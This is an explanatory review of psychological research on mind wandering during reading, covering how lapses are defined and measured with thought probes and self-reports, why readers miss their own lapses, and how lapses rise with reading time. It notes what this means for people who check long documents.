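# Mind wandering and mindless reading during long texts

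## Reading while thinking of something else

Most readers have reached the end of a page and realised that they took in nothing on it. Their eyes moved along the lines while they thought about dinner or a job still to do. Psychologists use the term *mind wandering* for thought that has shifted from the current task to something unrelated. Mind wandering while the eyes keep moving over the text is *mindless reading*, and one episode of mind wandering during reading is a *lapse*.

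Readers can be slow to notice that their minds have wandered. Schooler, Smallwood and colleagues, in *Meta-awareness, perceptual decoupling and the wandering mind* (2011), trace this delay to two processes that vary separately. *Decoupling* is a loosening of the link between what the text presents and what the reader's mind processes. *Meta-awareness*, the explicit awareness of one's current thoughts, comes and goes. Some readers know that they have drifted ("tuning out"), while others don't realize it ("zoning out") until meta-awareness returns, perhaps several paragraphs later.

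Mindless reading matters to anyone who relies on people to check long documents, such as contracts, safety reports or AI answers that paid raters compare and score. A checker may look at every line and sincerely believe they read it all, but miss the one faulty sentence because their mind wandered at that point. Nobody can tell from the final signature or score whether this happened.

### What a reader builds from a text

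Theories of comprehension commonly assume that readers represent a text at three levels. *Mind wandering during reading* (D'Mello and Mills, 2021), a review that spans psychology and computing, takes its account of these levels from the psychologist Walter Kintsch. The surface level holds the exact wording and syntax. The text base holds the propositions that the text states. The *situation model* is the reader's representation of what the text describes, including what the reader infers.

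A story might mention early on that the villain wears a hood, and many pages later that John is wearing one. A reader may remember the phrase "wearing a hood" (surface memory) or know that John has a hood on (the proposition), but must connect the two passages to conclude that John is the villain. In Kintsch's model, such connections form in two phases. The words first activate associated information with little filtering. Activation then settles on the concepts that connect to the rest of the text or to what the reader already knows, while irrelevant ones fade.

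Jonathan Smallwood, one of the psychologists who developed the idea of decoupling, used a similar scheme to explain the effects of a lapse. In his account, the reader processes the words less fully, so forms weaker propositions, and so builds a poorer situation model. Fabry and Kukkonen (2019), in *Reconsidering the Mind-Wandering Reader*, ask whether the levels have to fail together. A reader might follow the sequence of words closely and still not combine them into propositions. If so, a proofreader could catch a misspelling in a paragraph without taking in its argument.

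### Which thoughts count as a lapse

To build a situation model, readers have to think about things that are not on the page. A reader who pauses at John's hood and recalls the earlier scene has briefly left the sentence, but comprehension requires this. D'Mello and Mills therefore classify thoughts by whether they serve comprehension. Thoughts that help to construct, maintain or use the model are "comprehension-congruent", however far they go beyond the text. Examples include making an inference and asking oneself whether one has understood. A thought that does nothing for comprehension is "comprehension-incongruent", even if it is about the text itself. D'Mello and Mills give the example of noticing the typeface.

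Wondering how many pages remain is a borderline case. The thought concerns the task, so strictly it is not task-unrelated, but it adds nothing to the reader's understanding. In a 2015 experiment, Kopp and colleagues gave readers two keys to separate such thoughts from unrelated ones. Their instructions, which D'Mello and Mills reprint, told readers to report "zoning out" (any lapse they caught) when they noticed that they were thinking about something else altogether. Readers pressed a key labelled "task" if the thought was about the pages left or how the task made them feel, and a key labelled "other" if it was about something like last night's dinner. D'Mello and Mills class the thought about pages left as incongruent. A researcher who counted only task-unrelated thoughts would exclude it and get a lower rate of lapses from the same readers.

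Even a simple lapse of attention can begin with the normal process of understanding a text. The word "water" in a science text may bring to mind knowledge that the passage requires, a weekend at the beach, or a reminder to buy sparkling water. In a 2018 study described in the review, Faber and D'Mello examined what triggered people's stray thoughts while reading and while watching a film. The text or film triggered more than 70% of the personal memories and pieces of general knowledge, but only about 30% of the thoughts about the future and introspective thoughts. One participant went from "all the talk about water" to a beach near home, then to a high-school job on that beach, then to a former crush. At some point these thoughts stopped helping comprehension, but there is no clear boundary between the ones that helped and the ones that didn't.

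### The dispute over definition

According to D'Mello and Mills, more than 90% of studies measure mind wandering as task-unrelated thought. Christoff, Irving and colleagues (2016) object in *Mind-wandering as spontaneous thought* that this definition describes what a thought is about but ignores how thought moves. Wandering means moving about without a fixed course, whereas rumination, in which a person keeps returning to one painful theme, hardly moves at all, even though it is usually unrelated to the task. They also find the word "task" too loose. If finishing an essay by the end of the week counts as a task, then much of the mind wandering during an experiment is task-related.

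Their alternative defines mind wandering as thought that is relatively free from two kinds of constraint. People impose deliberate constraints on themselves, as when they drag their attention back to a dull lecture. Automatic constraints hold attention without effort, as when a fly buzzes in a quiet library or a worry persists. On this view, deliberate constraint is weakest in dreaming, stronger in mind wandering, and stronger still in creative or goal-directed thinking. Thoughts under strong automatic constraint, such as rumination, do not count as mind wandering.

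Seli, Kane and colleagues, in *Mind-Wandering as a Natural Kind* (2018), decline to pick a winner, because every candidate excludes something that most people would recognise as mind wandering:

| Proposed defining feature | A case it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to the current task | A bus passenger with no task, whose thoughts drift |
| Unintentional | A student who deliberately plans a dinner date during a calculus class |
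| Independent of the surroundings | A diner who replays an argument with the sibling in the next seat |
| Meandering and unguided | A person whose off-task thoughts keep circling one subject |

Some researchers propose treating mind wandering as Wittgenstein treated games, as a family whose members have overlapping features but no single feature common to all. On this view, some varieties are more typical than others, and researchers should say which one they measured.

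Christoff and colleagues answered that such a broad family includes almost any internally generated thought. Seli and colleagues replied, in *The Family-Resemblances Framework for Mind-Wandering Remains Well Clad* (2018), that "relatively unconstrained" draws no boundary either. They asked why, if people rated their thoughts from 1 to 10 for constraint, a 5 should fall on one side and a 4 on the other. The objection is fair, but it only gives the family view a reason to do without a boundary. Interviews and surveys have not settled the question. A comparison published in 2026, *Mind-wandering in China and the UK*, found that participants experienced all seven forms it considered and that no existing construct covered everything they reported. Its proposed taxonomy adds people's reasons for drifting and their judgement of the effects.

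Research on reading has mostly avoided the dispute. Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, note that reading researchers usually take mind wandering to mean an unintentional lapse of attention and score the reader simply as on or off task. This is sensible when the goal is to know whether someone took in a page. A reader stuck on one grievance and a reader drifting from one topic to another differ in how their thoughts move, but neither is attending to the page.

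Scoring readers as on or off task assumes that "on task" has a clear meaning, and for literature it may not. Fabry and Kukkonen discuss Thomas Mann's *Confessions of Felix Krull*, whose narrator watches a horse act at the circus while his mind keeps returning to a trapeze artist. A reader whose thoughts drift along with his may be following the novel's design. Trasmundi and Toro go further in *Mind wandering in reading* (2023), arguing that some mind wandering contributes to imaginative reading. They filmed readers who paused briefly, sometimes keeping a finger on their place, and then resumed without apparent loss of attention. These are a few qualitative examples from a pilot study, and Trasmundi and Toro do not claim that drifting helps in every kind of reading. The objection to on/off scoring matters a good deal for novels but much less for a manual or an audit report, where the reader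 needs to know what the text says and whether it is right.

### Why minds wander

In *The restless mind* (2006), Smallwood and Schooler argued that mind wandering draws on "executive resources", the limited mental capacity people use to direct attention and pursue goals. When a task leaves some of this capacity unused, unrelated thoughts can take it up. Readers should therefore be prone to lapses when a text is undemanding. Smallwood and Schooler also saw a difficulty for their idea, because people normally exercise control on purpose, while mind wandering often begins without any intention to think of something else.

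Jennifer McVay and Michael Kane proposed nearly the reverse, that minds wander when control fails. As Robison and Unsworth (2017) summarise the theory, how much a person's mind wanders depends both on their ability to keep the current goal active and resist irrelevant thoughts, and on how pressing their own concerns are. There is evidence for both parts. People with lower *working memory capacity*, the measured ability to hold and use information while resisting distraction, report more mind wandering, according to the review *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective* (2022). Kopp and colleagues found that readers' minds wandered significantly more when their attention had been directed to current concerns, such as short-term plans, before they began a text.

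However, the link with working memory is weak. *Why does the mind wander?* (2019) quotes Kane and McVay's own estimate that working memory capacity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's rates of task-unrelated thought. The theory also explains only some mind wandering. Seli and colleagues point out that a student who plans a dinner date in calculus class is still in control of their attention, but is using it for something other than the class.

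The two accounts make different predictions about when minds wander. If mind wandering uses executive resources, it should be most frequent when a task needs few of them. If it results from a failure of executive control, it should be more frequent when a text is difficult. Experiments have found frequent mind wandering both in very easy laboratory tasks and in difficult texts, so neither account can be the whole explanation.

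In 2013 Smallwood suggested that existing theories of mind wandering answer different questions. His *process-occurrence framework* separates the event that starts a lapse from the process that keeps it going. For example, a reader with an unpaid bill may reach a dull paragraph, lose control of their attention and start thinking about the bill. This is the failure McVay and Kane describe. Continuing to think about the bill, by working out the sum and rehearsing the phone call, requires executive resources, and the lapse continues if reading leaves enough of them free. In a comment titled *Disentangling Decoupling* (2013), Franklin, Schooler and colleagues credited the framework with separating why mind wandering starts from how it continues, and with giving researchers a way to compare existing theories.

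D'Mello and Mills build the framework into their own working theory and add a loop in which one lapse makes another more likely. A reader who misses part of the text has a weaker mental model of it, struggles to follow what comes next, and so loses control of attention more easily. The loop is plausible, but they offer it as part of a provisional account, and it is harder to test than the separate claims it combines.

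### How often it happens

D'Mello and Mills put mind wandering at roughly 20–30% of reading time. Mézière and colleagues give 20–40%, citing earlier work by Schooler and colleagues. Both are reviewers' round figures, and they depend on how mind wandering is measured. Most of the underlying studies interrupt readers with *thought probes*, which ask whether they were attending to the text just before, and treat the share of "no" answers as the share of time spent mind wandering. In an early study reported by Schooler and colleagues, about 15% of probes caught a lapse, which is below both ranges, though readers also caught themselves about four times in 45 minutes. Results also vary with the wording of the probe and with whether thoughts about how many pages are left count as mind wandering. The readers were mostly students reading set texts in a laboratory, so these percentages are only a starting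 point for estimating how a professional checker reads.

The share of time spent mind wandering also doesn't show how often lapses occurred or how long they lasted. Someone whose mind wandered for a quarter of a twenty-minute reading may have drifted off ten times for half a minute each, or twice for two and a half minutes each. In Smallwood's terms, lapses start often in the first case and last long in the second. The reader might miss scattered sentences during the short lapses but whole pages during the long ones.

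## Measuring lapses with probes and self-reports

Researchers cannot observe readers' thoughts directly, so they mostly rely on readers to report their own lapses. They can interrupt readers with thought probes, and a lapse reported only in answer to a probe is called *probe-caught*. They can also ask readers to report a lapse whenever they notice one, which makes the lapse *self-caught*.

### How a probe study works

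Readers first need to know what counts as a lapse. In the instructions for their two-key experiment, Kopp and colleagues first told readers that their main task was to read the text for a short test. They then described the experience of realising that one has "no idea" what one just read. D'Mello and Mills note that the "no idea" wording encourages readers to monitor their understanding of the text rather than their thoughts. After this description, Kopp and colleagues introduced the term "zoning out" and the keys for reporting it. Finally, they reassured readers that zoning out is natural and that reporting it would not affect their test scores. They used this version for self-catching, but readers in a probe study need much the same explanation.

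Weinstein, de Lima and van der Zee (2018), in *Are you mind-wandering, or is your mind on task?*, gave 110 undergraduates a handheld clicker each and 20 minutes to read a 12-page transcript of a lecture on ecology. After a minute of practice, the students read at their own pace. A "ding" interrupted them ten times, at random intervals of 75 to 135 seconds, to announce a question on the screen at the front of the room. They then spent five minutes on a crossword and took a 20-question test on the text.

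The random timing matters because people adjust their attention to events they expect. In *On the Clock*, Seli, Carriere and colleagues (2018) paid participants to press a key whenever a clock hand pointed to 12, which happened every 20 seconds. Reports of mind wandering fell from the second quarter of each revolution to the last, by 12 percentage points in one sample and 9 in another. A reader who knew when the next probe was due could also return their attention to the text just in time. Some researchers space probes by the amount of text rather than by time. The recent reading study *Demotivated, but still attentive* placed 14 probes 155 to 280 words apart, always at the end of a sentence.

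A probe usually concerns what a person was thinking just before the interruption, since people soon forget stray thoughts. Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, told participants not to try to reconstruct their earlier thoughts. Depending on the study, participants may answer yes or no, choose between "on task" and "mind wandering", pick from a list of topics, or mark a point on a scale.

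The lapse rate, the share of probes at which readers report a lapse, depends on which readers and probes researchers count. Weinstein and colleagues dropped 18 students who had answered fewer than half of their probes. In one of their two groups, the remaining students reported mind wandering at 34% of all probes, but at 37% of the probes they answered.

### What 6 out of 20 means

Suppose a reader reports being off task at 6 of 20 probes. If the probes came at random moments and the reader answered accurately, the best estimate is that their mind wandered for 30% of the reading time. With only 20 probes, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20), or about 0.10. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 20 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, gives 15% to 52%. Both calculations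 treat the probes as independent, so they understate the uncertainty if one long lapse spans two probes.

Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 probes, or more than five hours of reading at one probe a minute. Averages over a group are much more precise. Among the 48 students, who reported mind wandering at an average of 34% of probes, individual rates had a standard deviation of 23 points, so the margin for the group's average is about 7 points.

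Researchers need only a few probes to compare how much different people's minds wander. In *A “Goldilocks zone” for mind-wandering reports?*, Welhaf, Meier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the answers of several hundred students who had done five attention and memory tasks. In one task, the average rate of mind wandering was 52% with two randomly chosen probes per student and 51% with 14. Correlations between mind wandering and other traits, such as working memory capacity, stabilised at about eight probes. But eight probes give a very imprecise estimate for one person. If a reader's mind wanders 30% of the time, the margin of error would be more than 30 percentage points, so a handful of probes could not show whether a particular checker had read a report attentively.

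### Readers who catch themselves

In a self-caught study, readers typically press a key each time they notice their mind has wandered. Varao-Sousa and Kingstone (2018, *Are mind wandering rates an artifact of the probe-caught method?*) used a paper version in psychology lectures. Students checked the box for the current ten-minute period whenever they noticed a thought unrelated to the lecture.

Self-catching resembles how people notice lapses in ordinary life, and it shows roughly when a reader became aware of a lapse. But readers have to notice the lapse and then remember to report it (Gilles, 2025). The method misses lapses they never notice, so Schooler, Reichle and Halpern (2004) also used probes.

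A count of self-caught lapses can't be converted into a share of reading time, because it includes only the lapses the reader noticed and doesn't show how long they lasted. Six self-caught lapses in 20 minutes would take up 5% of the time if each lasted ten seconds, and 30% if each lasted a minute. If the reader noticed only half of their lapses, and the others were just as long, the figures would be 10% and 60%. A rising count is also ambiguous, because the reader may be drifting more often or just getting better at noticing.

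Probes can detect lapses that the reader hasn't noticed, and they give an estimate of the share of reading time spent mind wandering. But each probe samples a single moment, so probes miss lapses that begin and end between them, and they don't show when a detected lapse began. A probe also interrupts the lapse, so researchers can't tell how long it would have lasted.

Researchers can use both methods at once if probes don't change how people catch themselves. Varao-Sousa and Kingstone tested this with 86 students who attended three lectures. The students reported self-caught lapses in all three, but answered six probes only in the second. They caught themselves an average of 6.7, 6.3 and 6.0 times, with no significant difference between lectures, and reported mind wandering at 40% of the probes. This is good evidence that a few probes don't change how often people catch themselves during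 a lecture. The result may not apply to reading, because a lecture continues through a probe, while a reader has to stop and find their place again.

Interruptions might also change how much people learn. In *The impact of thought probes and other encoding interruptions on memory*, Murphy and Brewer (2025) had participants study word lists with probes, with other interruptions or without interruption. Probes did not significantly change overall memory, although they may have affected memory for the words next to them. Connected text is a harder test because readers have to keep track of an argument across the interruption.

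### How the question changes the answer

Weinstein reviewed 145 probe studies from the preceding decade and counted at least 69 different combinations of question and response options. Of the 31 studies with a yes/no question, 29 asked people whether they were mind wandering and only two asked whether they were on task.

The experiment with the ecology lecture tested whether the wording of a probe affects how much mind wandering students report. Students who answered yes or no to a statement that their mind was on something other than the text reported mind wandering at 34% of probes. The rate was 23% among students who instead responded to a statement that their mind was on the text. This 11-point gap is about as wide as the whole 20–30% range that D'Mello and Mills give for mind wandering during reading.

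Both groups did about equally well on the test, so Weinstein and colleagues think the wording probably changed the students' answers rather than their attention. Students who were unsure may have agreed with whichever statement they were shown. This explanation seems likelier, although a short test might miss a modest difference in attention.

Schubert, Frischkorn and Rummel (2019), in *The validity of the online thought-probing procedure of mind wandering*, found no overall framing effect among 177 students. They changed only the order of the two options, "about the task" and "about other things", so their result suggests that order matters little, but doesn't show that people answer opposite yes/no questions consistently.

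The number of options also affects the rate. Seli, Beaty and colleagues (2018), in *How pervasive is mind wandering, really?*, sent probes to undergraduates' phones ten times a day for a week. Students with a yes/no question reported mind wandering 40% of the time. Others chose from five levels, from "completely focused" on what they were doing to "completely focused" on something else. Their rate depended on where the researchers drew the line:

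| Answers counted as mind wandering | Rate |
|---|---|
| Anything short of complete focus on the activity | 60% |
| Focus split between the activity and something else, or worse | 37% |
| Mostly or completely focused on something else | 21% |
| Completely focused on something else | 12% |

The yes/no rate is closest to 37%, which suggests that people say yes when at least about half of their attention is elsewhere. Kane and colleagues found that the same cut-off made the two kinds of probe agree in a laboratory task. A "30%" rate of mind wandering during reading may therefore include many moments when the reader was still half following the text. Kane and colleagues also describe an experiment by Robison and colleagues in which participants reported the most mind wandering when they had two response options, less when they had three and least when they had five. With only two options, people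 who were distracted by a noise or thinking of nothing in particular may have chosen "mind wandering" because they had no better option.

Longer gaps between probes tend to raise the reported rate of mind wandering. Seli, Carriere and colleagues (2013), in *How few and far between?*, asked people online to press a key in time with a metronome for about 15 minutes, and gave them between 5 and 25 probes. They fitted a line to the results and used it to predict a rate of 46% with probes every 30 seconds and 79% with probes every three minutes. The higher figure depends heavily on the fitted line, because the average gap was only 51 seconds. People with longer gaps did not keep time any less regularly, which suggests that spacing affected their reports more than their performance. Schubert and colleagues also found fewer reports of mind wandering with probes every 30 seconds than with probes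 every minute, but Robison and colleagues found no difference when they roughly doubled the number of probes.

Participants may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Repeated questions about mind wandering might lead them to think that researchers expect it, while students who want to seem diligent might hide it. Kane and colleagues review two experiments on these *demand effects*. Zedelius and colleagues told some readers that an eye tracker would check their reports, and those readers reported as many lapses as the others. Vinski and Watter gave some participants a word task meant to encourage honesty, and those participants reported less mind wandering than the rest. Kane and colleagues doubt this result, partly because direct attempts to replicate the original honesty task have failed.

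### Whether people infer lapses from their mistakes

In *The troubling science of neurophenomenology* (2018), Head and Helton made the more basic criticism that researchers use reports of mind wandering to explain performance, even though people give those reports after they have performed. Someone who has just made an obvious mistake may conclude that their mind must have wandered.

Head and Helton tested this with a task in which people respond to most digits but not to a rare one. Some participants also saw words between the digits. After the final rare digit, Head and Helton asked whether a word had just appeared, tested whether participants could recognise it, and then asked what they had been thinking about. Reports of mind wandering depended on whether participants had responded correctly to the digit, but not on whether they remembered the word. If their minds had drifted from the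 screen, they should have remembered the word less well too.

Kane and colleagues call this an unfair test because the unexpected memory questions came between the experience and the report, and participants gave only one report, with no warning or practice. This is a strong objection to the experiment, but the underlying worry about biased reports has some support. In a similar task, Schubert and colleagues found that students were more likely to report mind wandering after mistakes than after correct responses. This doesn't prove a bias, since real lapses cause mistakes. But students also reported more mind wandering after the rare items in general, where mistakes are common and easy to notice.

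*Can participants authoritatively report on the emotional valence of their mind wandering?* (2025) does not settle the question in its title. Participants were more confident when they reported unpleasant stray thoughts than neutral or pleasant ones. Their confidence affected the link between pleasant thoughts and accuracy on the rare items, but not the links between mind wandering and less noticeable signs such as uneven response times.

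Reading rarely produces such obvious mistakes, so readers have fewer clues that they have lapsed. But they do notice when they have stopped following the text, and Kopp and colleagues describe this in their instructions as the typical sign of zoning out. A reader could mistake confusion over a difficult paragraph for mind wandering, which would inflate the reported rate of mind wandering for hard texts.

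### What self-reports are good for

Schubert and colleagues distinguish the average rate of mind wandering from the ranking of individuals. If a probe's wording adds ten percentage points to everyone's rate, it distorts the estimate of how often minds wander but leaves people in the same order. In their experiment, the spacing of probes and the order of response options had little effect on how mind wandering correlated with task performance, working memory or a questionnaire on everyday mind wandering. By the same logic, if researchers use identical probes to compare two page layouts, the difference between the two rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

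The rankings are still rough. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions ranks people (1 is perfect), ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in the experiment. Schubert and colleagues also caution that their results may not carry over to reading, where frequent probes could interfere with comprehension.

Kane and colleagues ran a larger test with more than 1,000 students, who answered probes during two attention tasks. Some reported what they were thinking about, others whether they had drifted on purpose, and others how far they had drifted. In one task, the three kinds of probe gave similar rates of mind wandering, between 48% and 52%. In the other, the rate was 45% for probes about content, but 34% for intention and 31% for depth. With every kind of probe, students whose minds wandered more in one task tended to wander more in the other (correlations of 0.61 to 0.65).

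Kane and colleagues provisionally recommend asking about the content of thoughts. Students were more confident in those answers, and people generally know what they are thinking better than they know why. Recent laboratory studies use this format widely but not exclusively. For example, *Are the correlates of mind wandering consistent across younger and older adults?* used eight categories of thought in three tasks and a sliding scale from 0 to 100 in a fourth.

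The best evidence that such reports reflect something real is that they are linked to signs people can't easily observe in themselves. Kane and colleagues cite links between reported mind wandering and pupil size, brain activity and uneven response times. D'Mello and Mills report that mind wandering during reading is also linked to eye movements, which later researchers have used to detect lapses without asking the reader.

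## Lapses that readers do not notice

Mind wandering is called tuning out when readers know that their minds are elsewhere, and zoning out when they don't. Readers who are zoning out are still thinking about something. They may vividly replay last night's argument, for example, without it occurring to them that they are supposed to be reading.

Chin and Schooler (2009), in *Meta-Awareness*, compare reading to flying a plane. An autopilot can keep the eyes moving well enough to recognise words, but only the pilot, meta-awareness, can notice that the reader isn't taking them in. Readers make this check only now and then, because it uses capacity that the task may need. When they notice a lapse, they often feel as if they have just woken up, and they search for the last sentence they remember attending to.

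### The argument from probes

It is hard to show that people miss their own lapses, because anyone who reports a lapse has already noticed it. Schooler, Reichle and Halpern (2004), in *Zoning out while reading*, dealt with this problem by combining self-catching with probes. One group read passages for 45 minutes and reported every time they caught themselves "zoning out", which meant any lapse. A second group did the same but also answered occasional probes. The researchers asked readers whether they had been aware of a lapse before they reported it.

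On average, readers caught their own minds wandering about 5.4 times, or roughly once every eight minutes. Dean's summary *How Much Do You 'Zone Out' While Reading?*, which quotes the chapter, gives a probe-caught rate of about 13%. The 2011 review by Schooler, Smallwood and colleagues gives slightly different figures for early work of this kind. Readers said they had been thinking about the text in less than 3% of lapses, school-related topics in 27%, fantasies in 19%, themselves in 11% and nothing at all in another 18%.

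Seli, Ralph and colleagues (2017) argue in *Intentionality and meta-awareness of mind wandering* that readers who knew they had drifted should already have reported it and, presumably, gone back to the text. Readers who are still thinking of something else when probed had therefore probably not noticed.

This shows only that the reader was unaware at that moment. The reader might have noticed the lapse ten seconds later if the probe had not come first. The 2004 figures are compatible with readers eventually noticing every lapse. Thirteen per cent of 45 minutes is just under six minutes, and 5.4 lapses would fill that time if each lasted about 65 seconds. But the figures fit equally well if readers had about twelve half-minute lapses and noticed fewer than half of them.

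If someone checking a document eventually notices every lapse, they miss about a minute of text at a time but can go back and reread it. If more than half of the lapses go unnoticed, the checker won't know to reread those passages.

### Alcohol and craving

If noticing a lapse is a separate process from having one, some conditions should increase lapses without a matching increase in self-catches. In *Lost in the Sauce*, Sayette, Reichle and Schooler (2009) tested this by giving 54 men either vodka with cranberry juice or a placebo of flat tonic water and juice, served in a glass smeared with vodka to make it convincing. The vodka group's blood alcohol averaged 0.067% just before reading.

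The men then had 30 minutes to read up to 34 pages of *War and Peace*, which none of them had read before. They pressed a key whenever they caught themselves zoning out (again meaning any lapse). A probe also interrupted them two to four minutes after each key press or previous probe. The analysis excluded four men who had scored well below chance on the comprehension test, leaving 50.

Sayette, Schooler and Reichle (2010), in *Out for a Smoke*, repeated the reading task with 44 people who smoked at least 15 cigarettes a day and had not smoked for at least six hours. One group smoked a cigarette before reading, while the other (the craving group) had to wait until the experiment was over. On average, the first group rated their craving at 18 out of 100 and the craving group rated theirs at 48. The analysis left out two people from the craving group, again for very low comprehension scores.

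| Group | Probes that caught a lapse | Self-caught lapses per reader | Self-caught lapses expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 12% | 1.48 | – |
| Alcohol | 25% | 1.24 | 3.09 |
| Low craving | 5.6% | 1.18 | – |
| Craving | 19.9% | 1.52 | 4.19 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that self-catches rise in proportion to probe-caught lapses. Probes caught the drinkers 2.09 times as often as the placebo group, which caught itself 1.48 times. If the drinkers had been equally good at noticing their lapses, they should have caught themselves 2.09 × 1.48 = 3.09 times, but they did so only 1.24 times. The smokers who craved a cigarette fell even further short of their expected number.

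Both papers conclude that the condition they studied, alcohol in one and craving in the other, increased lapses and made people worse at noticing them. Alcohol reduces working memory capacity, and craving may take up mental resources that people would otherwise use to monitor their thoughts.

Sayette and colleagues concede that probes may have caught the drinkers before they could catch themselves, but this cannot easily account for the whole shortfall. The drinkers averaged 1.52 probe-caught lapses. Even if they had been about to notice every one, their self-caught total would have been 2.76, still below the expected 3.09. The same calculation for the craving smokers gives 3.00 against an expected 4.19.

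A bigger worry is that the expected figures treat the multipliers as exact, although they come from small groups. The standard errors in the alcohol paper suggest that the true multiplier for alcohol could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.9. At the lower end, the drinkers would be expected to catch themselves about 1.65 times, which is close to the number of times they actually did. The multiplier for craving is even less certain, because the low-craving rate is based on only about eight probe-caught lapses among 17 smokers.

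The two experiments had consistent results, which are fair evidence that people can spend more time mind wandering without catching themselves more often. They do not show precisely how much worse people became at noticing lapses, or whether the drinkers missed more of them entirely or just took longer to notice them.

### Asking people whether they knew

Researchers can also ask people whether they were aware of a lapse. In *Going AWOL in the Brain*, Smallwood, Beach and colleagues had 22 people press a button for every digit on a screen but not for the letter X. After each block of 30 to 90 seconds, participants said whether they had just been on task, tuned out (aware that their mind was wandering) or zoned out (unaware of it). They had been tuned out at 30% of these probes and zoned out at 24%, so by their own account they had been unaware of a little under half of their lapses.

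The researchers also recorded a brain response that reflects how much attention people give to what is on the screen. On average, it was weaker before both kinds of lapse than when people were on task, although the difference for zoning out fell just short of statistical significance. The response did not differ reliably between the two kinds of lapse. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but there was no sign that people who knew they had drifted took in more of the task than people who had not noticed.

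In data reanalyzed by Seli and colleagues, 80 students pressed a key in time with a metronome and answered 18 probes. They reported mind wandering at 64% of the probes, and in a clear majority of those cases they said they had been aware of it.

Neither of these experiments involved reading, and neither required people to report lapses as they noticed them. Participants who knew that their minds had wandered had no reason to mention it before the probe. Without an instruction to report, probes catch many lapses that people already know about. The results therefore do not contradict the argument from probes, but they show how much it depends on people following that instruction.

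Readers may notice a lapse but forget to press the key, or decide that a brief one isn't worth reporting. Seli and colleagues suggest that people have a threshold for how far their minds must drift before they report it, and they cite evidence that people catch themselves more often when paid to do so. Readers therefore probably knew about some probe-caught lapses but had not reported them. However, when asked about their awareness in the 2004 reading experiment, readers often said that they had been unaware of a lapse, particularly when a probe had caught it.

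A weakness of such answers is that people give them after the question has drawn their attention to the lapse. They must judge what they knew a moment earlier, and may instead go by how surprised they feel. Smallwood and colleagues describe zoning out as being surprised to find oneself off task.

Readers may also be only partly aware of a lapse. A student whom Trasmundi and Toro interviewed described reading one sentence about five times and still having no idea what it said. They call this zoning out, yet she must have known that she was reading and that the sentence made no sense to her, because she kept going back to it. She was not aware of what was drawing her thoughts away.

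A yes/no question about awareness cannot capture a case like this. *Bridging the Gap*, a philosophical commentary on Schooler's work, makes a related criticism, that the distinction between experience and meta-awareness relies on an underspecified notion of "reflection". Reading behavior also changes before a reader reports a lapse: *Eye movements during mindless reading* (Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler, 2010) found that eye movements were especially erratic just before readers caught themselves mind wandering.

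### Unaware does not mean unintentional

When a lapse begins, readers are probably aware of it if they chose it and unaware of it if it simply happened. But a lapse can last for minutes, and their awareness can change during that time, however the lapse began.

A reader might decide at the end of a paragraph to plan the weekend, become absorbed in train times, and turn two more pages without realising it. That lapse began intentionally and continued without awareness. Another reader might start thinking about an unpaid bill without meaning to, notice at once, but go on worrying.

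Seli and colleagues looked for both patterns in a second metronome experiment, with 80 students. The students pressed a key whenever they caught their minds wandering, and also answered probes. For each lapse, they said whether it was intentional.

Among students who caught their minds wandering at least once, about 74% of self-caught lapses had been unintentional. This is good evidence that people can be aware of a lapse without having intended it, as long as they can tell how it began. Seli and colleagues acknowledge that this ability is uncertain, since people sometimes claim to have intended things that they did not start.

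The evidence for the opposite pattern is weaker. Students reported intentional mind wandering at about 12% of probes, and Seli and colleagues infer that these lapses began on purpose and continued without awareness. They assume that students had not noticed the lapses that probes caught, which is least safe to assume when the lapse is intentional. A student who has deliberately stopped attending to a metronome may know it and not bother to press a key. Deliberate lapses surely do sometimes continue unnoticed, but this experiment cannot show how often.

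A conscientious reader who never drifts on purpose can still fail to take in a page. Readers who let their minds wander for a moment may drift for longer than they planned.

### How far to trust a sense of having paid attention

The experiments suggest that feeling attentive while checking a report is weak evidence of having been attentive, because the feeling depends on the lapses the checker noticed. Suppose one checker's mind wanders twice and they notice both times, while another's wanders six times and they notice once. If both judge by what they noticed, the second will feel more attentive and will know of fewer passages to reread.

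Counts of self-caught lapses were similarly misleading for the drinkers and the smokers. In the alcohol experiment, the drinkers caught themselves slightly less often than the sober men, with 1.24 lapses each against 1.48, but probes caught the drinkers twice as often. Among the smokers, the craving group caught themselves only slightly more often than the other group, but probes caught them more than three times as often. The craving group also answered fewer comprehension questions correctly, 64% against 77%.

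Sober readers miss lapses too. Men in the placebo group were mind wandering at 12% of probes, even though they had been told to watch for lapses and press a key to report them. People reading at work usually have no such instructions or key. A professional might still do better than a volunteer reading *War and Peace*, because the document matters to them and they are looking for something in it. These experiments do not show how much difference that makes, or whether tiredness at the end of a long day impairs noticing as alcohol seems to.

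Self-monitoring is more useful when it reveals a lapse than when it doesn't. A reader who realises they have been thinking about dinner has good reason to go back to the last passage they remember. A reader who notices no lapses may have read every line attentively, or their mind may have wandered and returned without their noticing.

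## Time on text and length of text

People's minds wander more the longer they read. There is also some evidence that their minds wander more when there is more text on the screen at once, which is called the *section length*. These are separate claims, because a 500-word passage takes about as long to read on one page as on 40 screens with a sentence each.

Whether attention lapses increase with reading time or with section length matters to anyone who checks documents. If they increase with time, the last pages of a long report get the least attention, whatever their layout. If they increase with section length, a layout with shorter sections might help, even in a short report.

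### How lapses build up during a task

The best evidence on time comes from a meta-analysis of individual people's answers rather than published averages. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (Zanesco, Denkova and Jha, 2025) pooled almost half a million probe responses from more than 10,000 people in 68 research reports. The tasks included reading, listening to lectures and pressing keys in response to digits. The researchers estimated how often each group's minds wandered at the start and how quickly that changed, and found that the rate rose overall.

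For probes with yes/no answers, their basic model gives the probability *p* that someone is off task after *t* minutes:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here *a* sets the starting rate and *b* sets how fast the rate changes. The odds of being off task are the chance of being off task divided by the chance of being on task. They start at e^a, and each minute multiplies them by e^b.

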